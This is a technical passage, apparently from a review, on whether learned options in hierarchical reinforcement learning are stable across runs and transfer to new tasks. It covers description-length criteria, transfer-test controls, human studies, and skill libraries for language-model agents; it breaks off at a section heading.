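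Low drift does not show that the subtasks are good, since a random representation that never changes has no drift. Even when one run settles on sensible subtasks, the next may settle on different ones.

### Thirty-two ways to cut six steps

A route of six steps has five gaps between steps, and at each gap an agent can either end its current option or continue it. That gives 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide the route, from one option that lasts six steps to six that last one step each. A route of 20 steps has 524,288 possible divisions. Every division of a given route has the same moves, rewards and return, even with discounting, because an option that lasts *k* steps discounts whatever follows by γᵏ.

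In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), the high-level policy chooses both an option and how long to run it. Running an option once for *k* steps earns the same reward as running it twice for *k*/2 steps, and the method uses this equivalence to prevent option collapse. A bonus for varied choices encourages the agent to use all the durations equally often, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one way of dividing its behavior into segments.

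An objective makes options identifiable if, with unlimited data, all of its best solutions contain the same options apart from their names. Maximising return doesn't do this, and neither does maximising the probability of the recorded actions, the usual objective for extracting options from recorded behaviour. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Options via Compression* that one option per whole route and one option per single step can both reproduce the recordings perfectly, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

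### Storing a shared segment once

The main candidate is description length. Suppose an agent must record solutions to ten tasks, each six moves long. All ten solutions end with the same three moves, which lead through a doorway. The first three moves vary unpredictably, except that the third is the same in three of the solutions.

With four possible moves, each move takes 2 bits, so the ten routes take 120 bits. If the agent stores one option, there are five symbols, and each symbol takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Storing the option takes one symbol per move plus one to mark the end.

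| Stored option | Bits to store it | Bits for the ten routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| The last two moves | 7.0 | 116.1 | 123.1 |
| The last three moves | 9.3 | 92.9 | 102.2 |
| The last four moves, the same in only three routes | 11.6 | 118.4 | 130.0 |

The shortest description stores exactly the shared segment.

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, apply the same principle to complete hierarchies. They ask how probable the best solutions to a set of tasks would be if an agent with a given set of options filled in its policies at random. In their setting, the probability is

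$$P=\prod_i (d_i+o_i)^{-x_i}\,d_i^{-y_i}$$

For step *i*, *d* is the number of single moves available and *o* is the number of options the agent can start. The value of *x* is 1 if the step requires a new decision by the high-level policy, and *y* is 1 if it requires a new decision inside an option. Each is 0 otherwise.

In a cell with four moves and two options, a new high-level decision takes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and a new decision inside an option takes 2 bits. When the agent reuses the option in another task, the decisions inside it take no additional bits. But adding options makes every high-level decision take more bits.

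The most probable hierarchy has the shortest code. Solway and colleagues prove that it also minimises the geometric mean of the number of random attempts needed to find the solution to a task or subtask. The best divisions are at the doorways in a grid of four rooms and at the moves of the largest disc in Towers of Hanoi, and clustering also finds these boundaries. An agent with options for reaching the corners of the rooms learned much more slowly than a flat agent.

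### Description length in a learning agent

Solway and colleagues calculate the best hierarchy from solutions they already have. Jiang and colleagues turned the idea into a training objective for neural networks, in a method called LOVE. It looks for options that reproduce the recorded actions well while minimising

$$n_s\,H(z)$$

where $n_s$ is the average number of options per route and *H*(*z*) is the entropy of the choice of option, which is the average length of its code.

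They first tested it on sequences of coloured frames, where each colour lasts three frames and the correct boundaries are known. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted boundaries that are correct) with recall (the share of correct boundaries that the method finds). The table gives the mean and spread over five seeds.

| Data | F1, trained to reproduce the data only | F1, LOVE |
|---|---|---|
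| Colours independent of one another | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Colours that depend on the previous one | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

Both methods reproduced the data about equally well, but LOVE found the boundaries more accurately and its scores varied much less between seeds. Description length therefore seems to improve both accuracy and stability.

In a grid where the agent collects objects in order, LOVE's options matched "go to an object and pick it up" with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.94. Two methods without the description-length term ended an option after almost every step, so their recall was close to 1 but their precision was only 0.19. Jiang and colleagues trained each model from three random starting points and kept the run that scored best on the model's own objective. This is reasonable for obtaining good options, but it hides some of the variation between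 runs.

LOVE also counts only the bits needed to name the options in each route, not the bits needed to store the options. In the ten-task example, giving each whole route its own option would take only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per route, compared with about 9.2 for three single moves and the shared option. Ten options that the agent never reuses would therefore score better than the shared one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest that neural networks tend towards simple solutions anyway. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) roughly accounts for the missing bits by limiting the number of options.

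### How the tasks determine the answer

In the ten-task example, changing the tasks changes which options the agent should store, even on the same grid. With only three tasks whose routes share just the last three moves, the total description takes 37.2 bits if the agent stores that segment and 36 bits if it stores nothing, so it should store no options. If all ten routes shared their last four moves, storing those four moves as an option would give the shortest description, at 81.3 bits. If all ten tasks were identical, the agent should store the entire route as one option, which would take 39.5 bits. Two runs with different tasks can therefore produce different options even when both find the shortest description.

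Solway and colleagues assume that the agent faces every combination of start and goal in the grid. This is a natural choice for a general-purpose set of options, but few agents have such balanced experience. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reports experiments in which the tasks and rewards people encountered influenced the hierarchy they discovered, which could help or hurt them on new tasks.

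Even a fixed set of tasks may not fully determine the options. Many pairs of cells are joined by several equally short routes, and Solway and colleagues found that the choice among these routes sometimes affected the best division. In the four-room grid, the best division always separated the rooms, but it sometimes also picked out a single cell near the middle of one. They regarded this as a nuisance and removed it by searching 100,000 sets of routes for the one that best matched the average use of each link. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* instead averages the description length over ten random choices of routes. A learning agent usually does neither, so random differences in its early routes could lead it to learn different options.

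Exact ties also occur. In one of the graphs that Solway and colleagues used, the single state in the middle can belong to the left or right region without changing the score. Description length therefore narrows the choice of options considerably but doesn't always determine a unique set.

The criterion also helps little when solutions share few segments. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) measured how much experience agents needed with LOVE's options, relative to agents without them. In a collecting task whose solutions compress easily, agents with the options needed about 0.02 per cent as much. In the 8-puzzle and a small Rubik's cube, whose solutions compress poorly, they needed 64 and 73 per cent. These figures are averages over five seeds and count any run in which the options didn't help as 100 per cent, so they understate the harm in runs where agents with options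 failed to learn.

A short description can also omit something rare but important, such as an emergency stop that appears in one route out of a thousand. *SkillZip* (2026), which compresses written skills for language-model agents, therefore forbids deleting a unique rule.

### Comparing options from two runs

Measuring stability across seeds requires comparing the options themselves. The numbering of options is arbitrary, so option 1 in one run may correspond to option 3 in another. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

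1. Train several agents with different seeds but the same tasks, and keep every run, including the failures.
2. Put every option in the same set of test states. Otherwise two options may look different only because the agents visited different places.
3. For each pair of options from two runs, calculate how often they choose the same move and how much their end states overlap. If P and P′ are the probabilities of ending in each state *x*, the overlap is

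$$1-\tfrac12\sum_x \lvert P(x)-P'(x)\rvert$$

4. Pair up the options so that total agreement is as high as possible. Eight options allow 40,320 pairings, but standard assignment algorithms find the best one quickly.
5. Repeat the matching with control options that have no real subtasks, and correct the score for chance:

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

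The correction matters because choosing the best pairing also increases the number of matches expected by chance. Suppose two agents each have four options, and each option ends at one of the four doorways in FourRooms, picked at random. If the options were compared in numbered order, an average of 25 per cent would agree. With the best pairing, the average is 54 per cent. If three of the four options match, the raw agreement is 75 per cent, but the corrected score is only 0.46.

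Random options are too weak a control when options are compared by the moves they choose. Two agents trained to reach the same goal will choose the same moves in many cells because both have learned the route, even if neither has real subtasks. A better control cuts each agent's own routes at random places, with as many cuts as the learned options make. The learned options should agree across agents more than these random segments do.

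This comparison would probably give scores close to chance for the FourRooms options that chose wrong moves about as often as random lists. For options built from clusters, an extra control is to rerun the clustering on the same graph, because near-ties can change the clusters even when the agent's data stay the same.

One-to-one matching can also be too strict. If one agent has an option that leads through two rooms and another has a separate option for each room, the two agents may have found the same boundaries at different levels. The experimenter can check this by comparing where the agents cut the same routes, treating one agent's cuts as correct and calculating the precision and recall of the other's. This measure needs its own correction for the number of cuts, because two agents whose options have all collapsed to single steps will both cut at every step and agree perfectly.

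The same comparison works within a run if the experimenter saves copies of the agent during training. Options keep their numbers between copies, so the experimenter can compare each option with the same-numbered option in an earlier copy, as well as with its best match there. If the best match is good but the same-numbered match is poor, the subtasks have survived but switched numbers. The switch still makes the high-level policy's old data misleading.

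## Do learned subtasks transfer to new tasks?

An option can appear in every run and still be useless on the next task, like the option from the first section that walks to one fixed goal cell. In the fifth test, the agent therefore uses its options on tasks it didn't train on. Researchers often report that old options speed up learning on these tasks, but almost any earlier practice does too, so the result means little without the right comparisons.

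### A transfer test and its controls

A sound test has four steps:

1. Before any training, the experimenter divides a family of tasks into training tasks and held-out tasks.
2. The agent learns its options on the training tasks.
3. The experimenter freezes each option's policy, start set and termination rule, and resets the high-level policy.
4. The agent learns a new high-level policy for each held-out task. The experimenter records its final performance and how many steps it needs to reach a fixed standard.

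If the agent keeps training the options in step 4, it may change them to suit the new task. Faster learning would then show only that the old options were a good starting point.

Four other agents should learn the same held-out tasks, each to rule out a different explanation.

| Control | What it rules out if the agent with options does better |
|---|---|
| A flat agent that starts from nothing | The held-out tasks are simply easy |
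| A flat agent that has the data from the training tasks but must learn its policy from scratch | The gain comes from knowing the environment, such as where the walls are |
| A flat agent that trained on the same tasks and then fine-tunes its policy | The gain comes from a policy that already does roughly the right thing |
| An agent with random options, equal in number and average length | The gain comes from committing to any direction for several steps |

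Suppose the agent with learned options needs 40,000 steps to reach the standard, and the four controls, in the same order, need 100,000, 60,000, 45,000 and 70,000. The options seem to save 60,000 steps compared with the first control, but they save only 5,000 compared with the third, the fine-tuned agent.

### Features that keep their meaning

An option can transfer to a new building if its policy uses agent-centred features, which describe the surroundings relative to the agent and so mean the same thing in every building. For example, an option that moves the agent right at row 4, column 7 fails in a building where the door is in row 6, but one that responds to an opening two cells to the agent's right still works. Klissarov and colleagues cite Konidaris and Barto (2007), among others, for the point that options can remain useful in unfamiliar conditions if the representation is suitable.

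An option's start set and termination rule also need portable features. Even if its policy is general, the option won't transfer if it can start only in the cells of one grid. The high-level policy still needs task-specific information, so the agent usually has to relearn that policy when the task changes.

Agent-centred features also have a drawback, because they can leave out the place an option is meant to reach. An agent that sees only the 7 by 7 cells centred on it can see three cells in each direction. In a room of 5 by 5 cells with a door in the middle of the east wall, it can see the door from 15 of the 25 cells. From the other ten, an option for reaching the door has to search for it or remember where it was.

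### Options trained for later use

Even with suitable features, training must give the agent a reason to learn reusable options. Kuric and van Hoof (2022), in *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning*, argue that existing end-to-end methods, which train the options directly on the task's reward, do this poorly. They identify several problems:

- An agent that trains on one task, as in the option-critic, has no incentive to learn options that suit any other.
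- An agent that maximises its average return over many tasks learns one compromise policy, although different tasks may require different moves in the same state.
- If the whole agent adapts to each task, much of the change may happen inside the options, which then aren't reusable.
- MLSH, an earlier method for learning shared options from many tasks, ends every option after a fixed number of steps. The right number varies between subtasks, and a move that fails at random can make the option end in the wrong place.

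By one practical standard, good options let an agent reach a high return on new tasks as fast as possible. The options should therefore stay fixed while only the high-level policy adapts, and the state should determine when they end. They should also last as long as they can while remaining reusable, since longer options leave fewer decisions to learn.

How long an option (a learned subtask) runs depends on how many options the agent has. Suppose four tasks share a starting point but have different goals. With four options, the agent can store one whole route in each, and none has to end early. With three, at least two tasks must share part of a route, so an option has to end where the routes separate. With two, the agent needs more such endings. So having fewer options than tasks forces the agent to find segments that tasks share.

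Kuric and van Hoof turn this standard into a training objective for their method, FAMP:

$$\max_{\text{options}}\ \mathbb E_{\text{tasks}}\left[\,G\big(\text{options},\ \text{high-level policy after } L \text{ updates}\big)\right]$$

For each training task, the agent starts with a high-level policy that picks options at random, and updates that policy *L* times while keeping the options fixed. It then changes the options in the direction that would have raised the return *G* after those updates. This adapts MAML, a technique that trains a network so that it can learn a new task in a few updates.

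### Results in the taxi and the maze

The first test used a taxi task with 48 training tasks and 12 held-out tasks, which differed in the positions of the taxi, passenger and destination. The agent could not observe the passenger's location or destination, so it had to learn them by trial and error. Over nine seeds, FAMP adapted faster than all the alternatives and reached an average return of −0.315. An agent that learned each task from scratch needed more than 200 episodes to overtake FAMP, and eventually reached −0.284. Each step reduces the return by 0.1, so if these returns are undiscounted, the difference between the two agents is equivalent to only about a third of a step per trip.

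The FAMP experiment included a fine-tuned flat agent for comparison, which many transfer studies lack. This agent was trained with the same procedure as FAMP but had only one option, and it performed worse. Options with a fixed length also performed worse than options with learned endings.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot in small mazes, nine for training and four held out. FAMP again did best on the held-out mazes. An agent that adapted its options along with its high-level policy had almost matched FAMP in the taxi task, but here it did worst of the agents with earlier training. Learning when to end each option mattered less than in the taxi task. FAMP did slightly better on the training mazes when its options had a fixed length, probably because the robot didn't have to switch options at an exact position.

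A flat MAML agent improved quickly in the mazes but leveled off well below the agents with options. RL², a flat agent with a memory, did about as well as flat MAML, so memory alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage. But FAMP trained on more than 20 times as many task samples as flat MAML. According to the paper's settings, FAMP trained for at least 2,500 rounds with 48 tasks each, and flat MAML for 320 rounds with 16 tasks each. Kuric and van Hoof trained each agent until it stopped improving or had run for a week, which makes the gap less serious, but the taxi comparison is fairer.

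Neither experiment included random options. The robot's options also raise doubts about the first test. One option moved the robot mostly up the maze and another mostly down, and the robot combined options to adjust its direction. Options like these can transfer well without matching any division of the maze.

### Choosing patterns by their future usefulness

*Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies* tries to estimate in advance which behaviour will transfer. In this paper, Cannon and Şimşek (2024) introduce Fracture Cluster Options, or FraCOs. A fracture is a starting state followed by a short sequence of actions. The method collects fractures from successful routes on many tasks, puts similar ones in a cluster, and scores each cluster by the average of three quantities:

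$$U=\tfrac13\left(P_a+P_f+H\right)$$

$P_a$ is the probability that a successful route contains the pattern, $P_f$ is the pattern's share of all fractures, and $H$ is an entropy term for how the pattern's use is spread over successful routes. The agent can estimate these only from tasks it has seen. If a pattern appears in 40 of 50 tasks, the estimate of $P_a$ is (40 + 1)/(50 + 2) = 0.79. If it appears in two of 50, the estimate is 3/52 = 0.06. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few tasks.

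The highest-scoring clusters become options, which then stay fixed. An option can start wherever a sequence of actions is likely enough to belong to its cluster, and it runs the most likely such sequence. The agent can repeat the procedure with these options as actions. In the grid experiments, each sequence has two actions, so a third-level option can last up to eight moves.

In the grids, the agent sees the 7 by 7 cells around it and a number for the direction of the goal. Cannon and Şimşek trained it on 50 goals in each of three grids, including FourRooms, and took 20 options at each level. They then tested it on ten new goals per grid. A further experiment used 100 random grids of 14 by 14 cells, built from smaller blocks, as training tasks, and its held-out tasks included unseen grids of 21 by 21 cells. Each experiment used ten seeds. In both, agents with more levels of options learned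 faster, and a flat agent learned slowest.

The improvement is notable because every extra option gives the agent another choice. With three levels, it could have 60 options as well as its four single moves. If every option can start, the chance of picking a particular move at random falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 64. The options evidently helped more than the extra choices hurt. The flat agent had the same view of the grid, so agent-centred features alone can't explain the difference. But it learned from scratch, so it is only the first control in the table. Comparing the options with random sequences of the same length would show how much of the gain depends on the usefulness score.

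The largest test used eight games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with levels generated by a program. Agents with options practised for 20 million steps on the first 100 levels of each game. Cannon and Şimşek then reset the high-level policy and trained the agents for another five million steps. On average, FraCOs did better than PPO, a related flat method called PPG, and a version of the option-critic, both on the first 100 levels and on new ones. The option-critic had the same 20 million steps of practice, so comparing it with FraCOs is a fair test of the two kinds of option, but the comparison with PPO and PPG is fair only if they also had equal practice.

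Images are hard to cluster, so in Procgen the method grouped fractures by their actions alone. Its options were common sequences of three actions, and a neural network decided when to start them. Moving the same way three times in a row may help in many games, whatever their subtasks are. The most important control here is therefore a set of random options, including some that just repeat one action.

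In the grids, many of the highest-scoring patterns pass through doorways, which suggests a link with the first test. FraCOs options are good evidence that behaviour can transfer, but because they normally end when the sequence runs out, wherever the agent is, they are much weaker evidence that behaviour divides at the right places.

### A stream of tasks

Nayyar and Srivastava designed CHiRP, the option-inventing agent described earlier, to carry largely independent options from one task to the next. For each new task, the agent searches for a chain of old options that leads to the goal. If the chain has a gap, the agent specifies where a new option should start and end, then learns a policy for it.

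The tests of CHiRP used streams of 20 random tasks in five domains, which were two kinds of maze, an office, a taxi task and a simplified Minecraft. Each agent had a fixed number of steps per task, and a task counted as solved if the final policy reached the goal in at least 90 of 100 attempts. Over ten trials, CHiRP solved a larger share of the tasks than every comparison method. The step counts include the steps used to discover options, so CHiRP did not gain an advantage from uncounted learning.

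The most informative comparison is between CHiRP and CAT+RL, which simplifies the state in the same way but has no options. CAT+RL came second, while PPO and the option-critic did poorly everywhere. The gap between CHiRP and CAT+RL can't be attributed to reusing options alone, because CHiRP also plans ahead and carries its simplified description of the state from task to task. Testing an agent that carried over only the description would help separate these effects.

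CHiRP also continues to train old options on new tasks, so its results don't show how well frozen options transfer. Recording each option's success rate on a new task before further training would show how much had transferred. The evidence that the options are independent consists of examples. Of the four taxi options, two mainly change the taxi's position and two mainly change the passenger's status. This is a plausible sign of independence, but a direct test would be to retrain one option and check whether the other three still work.

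### People who carry options to new problems

People also seem to store and reuse multi-step strategies. *Temporal and State Abstractions for Efficient Learning, Transfer, and Composition in Humans* (Xia and Collins, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants learned sequences of choices and then faced new problems. Participants transferred knowledge at several levels, from simple rules to longer strategies. A model with options (multi-step actions) could explain this pattern, but flat learning models and hierarchical models without options could not.

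Transfer that causes mistakes can also be evidence, because an old strategy can interfere only if the learner has stored it. Li, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer*, using a modified version of the task. Participants saw two shapes in turn and had to find which of four keys was right for each. The right key for the second shape depended on the earlier choice. After six blocks of practice with two sets of rules, some rules changed. The old rules returned in later blocks.

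The experiment measured how many key presses participants needed for the second shape. Guessing without repeats takes 2.5 presses on average. Participants improved from 1.90 presses to about 1.32 during practice. When the rules changed, they averaged 0.30 more presses over the first ten trials than in the last practised blocks. When the old rules returned, performance was not measurably worse than before the change. Li and colleagues conclude that people had created new options for the changed rules and left the old options intact.

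The extra 0.30 presses are weak evidence that old knowledge did harm, because participants had already practised the baseline rules, and any new rules would probably take more presses at first. To show harm, the experiment would need a comparison group that had learned something unrelated. Performance after the old rules returned is better evidence, because participants who had overwritten their old strategies would have had to learn them again.

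Newly stored options may be fragile. In a later test, participants who met changed rules they had already learned in one 32-trial block did no better than participants who met changed rules for the first time. Li and colleagues suggest that participants had not consolidated the new options enough to transfer them. All these results come from people who learned the task well, because the researchers excluded the 184 participants, out of 412, who had not.

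An experimenter could test whether an old subtask interferes with a new task by moving a door two cells north. If the agent has stored "walk to the old position of the door" as an option, it should at first go there rather than make errors in all directions. A fine-tuned flat agent might do the same because of its earlier training, so the test also has to show that the mistake depends on which option is running. The experimenter could start different options from the same cell and check that only the old door option sends the agent to the old position.

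### Why an option may fail on a new task

At least four faults could make an agent do badly on a new task, and not all of them are in the option. An experimenter can check for each fault by replacing one part of the agent with a correct version.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The option's policy is bad | Start the option in a suitable state and see whether it reaches its target |
| The start set is wrong | Try the option from every state where it could help, inside and outside its start set |
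| The option ends in the wrong place | Keep the policy but end it by hand at the right moment |
| The high-level policy doesn't choose it | Choose the option for the agent whenever it would help |

Suppose the high-level policy chooses the right option 60 per cent of the time, and the option can start, its policy works, and it ends correctly 90 per cent of the time each. If these events are independent, the agent succeeds about 44 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A perfect option would raise this to only 60 per cent, while a perfect high-level policy would raise it to 73 per cent. Low success on the new task could therefore lead a researcher to discard an option that mostly works.

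The experiments show signs of all four faults. Chang and colleagues found that agents could unlearn correct decisions when a task changed, which damages policies. Nayyar and Srivastava blame the option-critic's failure partly on its lack of start sets, which let the agent begin options where they were useless. In the taxi task, fixed lengths made options end in the wrong places. Kuric and van Hoof also warn that when there are many options, the high-level policy may not try them all in the ten episodes before its first update. In their taxi experiment, performance dropped slightly with 16 options, and also dropped with two, which were too few to represent every best route.

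Replacing an option's parts one at a time can miss combined faults. If an option has both a wrong start set and a bad policy, correcting only one may change nothing, so the experimenter should also replace parts in pairs.

### How many tasks repay the cost of discovery?

Options that transfer perfectly may still cost more than they save. If discovery takes *C* steps and each new task then takes *s* fewer steps, the agent breaks even after

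$$n=\frac{C}{s}$$

tasks. With a discovery cost of 2 million steps and a saving of 100,000 per task, that is 20 tasks.

The saving has to be an average over all new tasks, including those where the options slow the agent down. If the options save 100,000 steps on half the tasks and waste 20,000 on the other half, the average saving is 40,000 steps, and the agent needs 50 tasks to recover the 2 million steps it spent on discovery. But the agent may solve useful tasks while it discovers its options. If a flat agent would have spent 1.5 million steps on the same training tasks, discovery takes only 500,000 extra steps, and the agent recovers them after five new tasks at the original saving of 100,000 steps per task.

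In the taxi experiment, FAMP was set to train for 2,000 rounds, with 64 tasks per round and ten episodes per task both before and after adaptation, for a total of at least 2.56 million episodes. Even if its options saved 1,000 episodes on every new task, it would take 2,560 tasks to make up for that training, and the experiment had 60 in total. CHiRP did much better by this measure, since it was ahead of its rivals within 20 tasks even with discovery included.

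The calculation also assumes that every step uses the same amount of resources. If a robot practises in a simulator where each step uses a thousandth of the resources of a step on the real machine, 2 million simulated steps are equivalent to 2,000 real ones. Options that save 100,000 real steps per task would then make up for their training on the first task, provided they still work outside the simulator.

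## Do the skills that language-model agents save help on later tasks?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as running code, editing files or using an app. Many of these agents save skills, which are written procedures they can look up on later tasks. A skill is something like an option, but the model can write it in a few replies, without anyone training a policy. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in online collections, some of them probably duplicates. It is much less clear how often a skill that an agent writes for itself helps on a different task.

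### From a finished task to a stored skill

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, studied agents that save skills as follows:

1. The agent works on a task until it finishes or reaches a limit of 50 steps.
2. The model reads the record of what it did and writes one skill, with a short description and a body. In a text skill, the body lists the steps and anything that went unexpectedly. In a code skill, it is a Python function whose parameters replace details such as names and dates.
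3. The program stores the skill, merging or dropping it if its description is very close to an existing one.
4. On a later task, the program compares the new instruction with the stored descriptions. It adds up to five of the most similar skills to the model's prompt and loads any code so that the model can call it.

In one task, the agent had to order all the weightlifting benches in a shopping cart. When the model worked from the whole task, it wrote a single function that still had that task's product keyword as its default value. When it worked in subtasks, it wrote three functions, for logging in, filtering the cart and placing an order. An agent buying a different product, such as a lamp, could use all three.

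### How a skill differs from an option

The retrieval rule in step 4 roughly corresponds to an option's start set, and the body of the skill corresponds to the option's policy. Often nothing corresponds to the termination rule. A text skill is only advice within the model's prompt. Feng and colleagues even introduced such skills with the instruction "Adapt or ignore." The same skill can therefore lead to different actions in the same situation, so a planner can't treat it as one long action with known effects.

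A stored function is closer to an option because it runs until it returns, but the model still has to choose what to do next. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in the study, solved 27.3 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark without skills and 1.0 per cent with functions made from whole tasks. With these functions, it stopped within two steps in 69 per cent of the tasks because it called a stored function once and then quit, in effect treating the end of the function as the end of the task. With functions made from subtasks, it stopped this early in 0.2 per cent of tasks.

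### Skills from whole tasks and from subtasks

Feng and colleagues tested 11 models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three benchmarks. AppWorld has 417 tasks in simulated phone and web apps, OfficeBench has 300 tasks with documents and email, and KramaBench has 92 data-analysis tasks. They compared two agents using each model. One worked on each task as a whole and saved one skill from it. The other used the same model as a planner that proposed subtasks one at a time, and saved a skill from each subtask. The table shows average success and, in brackets, the change from the same agent without skills.

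| Skills | Whole-task agent | Subtask agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.8% |
| Text | 20.9% (−1.2) | 26.7% (+1.9) |
| Code | 18.0% (−4.1) | 25.3% (+0.5) |

On average, the agent did worse with skills saved from whole tasks and slightly better with skills saved from subtasks. Dividing the task helped more than saving skills did. Even without skills, the subtask agent scored 2.7 points higher than the whole-task agent, though it used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

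The 95 per cent intervals around these averages extend about two points in each direction. Most of them overlap, but the differences could still be real because all the agents worked on the same tasks. A repeat with four of the models and a new task order is better evidence. The effect of text skills from subtasks was +3.8 points in the first run and +3.6 in the second, and the effect of code skills from whole tasks was −8.6 and −6.9. The direction of these effects seems dependable for these four models. The average gain of 0.5 points for code skills from subtasks is too small to rely on.

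The averages also hide large differences between models. Counting from the full results, text skills from subtasks raised the score in 20 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in 12. On KramaBench they lowered it for six of the 11 models. Some of the largest exceptions are:

- Qwen3-235B did much better on AppWorld with text skills from whole tasks, rising from 7.4 to 18.0 per cent. Whole-task skills tended to help where the agent did badly without them.
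- Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, did best on AppWorld with code skills from subtasks, which raised its score from 68.3 to 77.5 per cent. Its whole-task code skills lowered the score from 68.1 to 52.3 per cent.
- Gemma-3-27B fell from 24.0 to 19.0 per cent on OfficeBench with text skills from subtasks.

Each model's KramaBench score is based on only 92 tasks, so its uncertainty interval is often nearly 20 points wide, and many of the smaller exceptions may be due to chance.

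The two agents differ in more than their skills, so Feng and colleagues also tested the whole-task agent, on Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, with the subtask agent's library. The agent received about as many skills per task as before but scored 9.9 points higher on average than with its own library. The effect therefore comes from the skills and doesn't require the agent to work in subtasks. Compared with having no skills, this library added 12.4 points on AppWorld and made little difference on the other two benchmarks.

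### A score for predicting which skills transfer

Feng and colleagues suggest that a reusable skill needs two properties. It should be close to at least one real task, and it should be relevant to many tasks. They measure both from the similarity $c_j$ between the skill and the instruction of task *j*, using the same kind of comparison as in retrieval:

$$\text{specificity}=\Pr\left[\max_j c_j\ \ge\ \text{similarity of two random tasks}\right]$$

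$$\text{abstractness}=\frac{1}{N}\exp\big(H(p)\big),\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{c_j/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/0.1}}$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *H* is entropy, computed with natural logarithms. Abstractness is close to 1 if the skill is equally similar to every task and close to 1/*N* if it resembles only one. The utility score is specificity times abstractness.

Suppose four tasks form six pairs, with similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Three skills might then score as follows.

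| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order the weightlifting benches" | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Place an order" | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| "Check your work" | 0.15 for each | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The middle skill wins because it fits two tasks reasonably well.

When Feng and colleagues sorted tasks into ten groups by the average utility of the skills retrieved for them, success rose almost steadily with utility. The rank correlation was 0.98 for the whole-task agent and 0.95 for the subtask agent. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't show that utility can predict the result of a single task. If each group mixes tasks from all three benchmarks, part of the correlation may also come from differences between benchmarks, because AppWorld had both the lowest average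 success and the lowest utility.

A more direct test by Feng and colleagues avoids this problem. They split each library into high-utility and low-utility halves, then ran the whole-task agent on the same tasks with one half at a time. They again used Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, and averaged the scores over text and code. The last column below is the same two models' average score without skills, taken from the main results.

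| Benchmark | Library | High-utility half | Low-utility half | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Whole tasks | 15.4% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| AppWorld | Subtasks | 30.5% | 29.6% | 17.4% |
| OfficeBench | Whole tasks | 30.3% | 26.0% | 37.7% |
| OfficeBench | Subtasks | 34.0% | 31.5% | 37.7% |
| KramaBench | Whole tasks | 38.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| KramaBench | Subtasks | 46.7% | 45.8% | 42.3% |

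The high-utility half did better in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that the score reflects something that affects success. But only the first comparison, 15.4 against 10.2 per cent, has intervals that don't overlap. On every benchmark, the agent still did worse with the high-utility half of the whole-task library than with no skills. A high score therefore means that a skill is better than others in its library, but the agent may still do better without it.

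### Where the subtask boundaries come from

The planner proposed the subtasks in this study. Its prompt limits it to five subtasks, allows a single command only as the last one, and reserves the last for completing the task. The boundaries therefore depend on both the model's judgement and the experimenters' instructions. Skills from subtasks might transfer better because the planner divides tasks at natural places, or only because the skills are shorter and each task yields more of them. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by cutting the same records at random points into the same number of pieces and having the model write a skill from each. The benefit recurred in repeated runs, but this doesn't show that the planner draws the same boundaries every time.

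Feng and colleagues saved a skill whether or not the agent had solved the task, and about three-quarters of the subtask skills came from unsolved tasks. The share was similar for text skills from whole tasks, so unsolved tasks don't explain the difference between the two levels. An agent that saved only successful procedures might benefit more from both kinds of skill.

### Skills written before the work is done

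On SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 professional tasks such as analysing financial filings or detecting network intrusions, Li and colleagues obtained much worse results with skills that agents wrote for themselves. Skills written by people raised average success from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent across 18 combinations of model and agent program. Self-written skills, tested on three of these combinations, lowered success by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 percentage points compared with no skills.

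This is worse than the result that first made the benchmark known. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version, self-generated skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average. The two versions used different agents and tasks, so the change is not a trend. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have also changed.

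In the current version, one session reads the instruction, inspects the files and writes the skills, but is told not to solve the task. A fresh session then tries to solve it with those skills. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write useful advice before attempting a task, and it provides little evidence about skills saved from experience. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to three causes: the second session never found some of the skills, some contained mistakes stated with confidence, and writing the skills took the place of work on the task.

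The gain from human-written skills is also likely to be smaller elsewhere, because the benchmark's rules required each task to be much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. Even so, the human-written skills lowered average success on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically by prescribing a more elaborate procedure than the task needed.

### Skills passed to another agent

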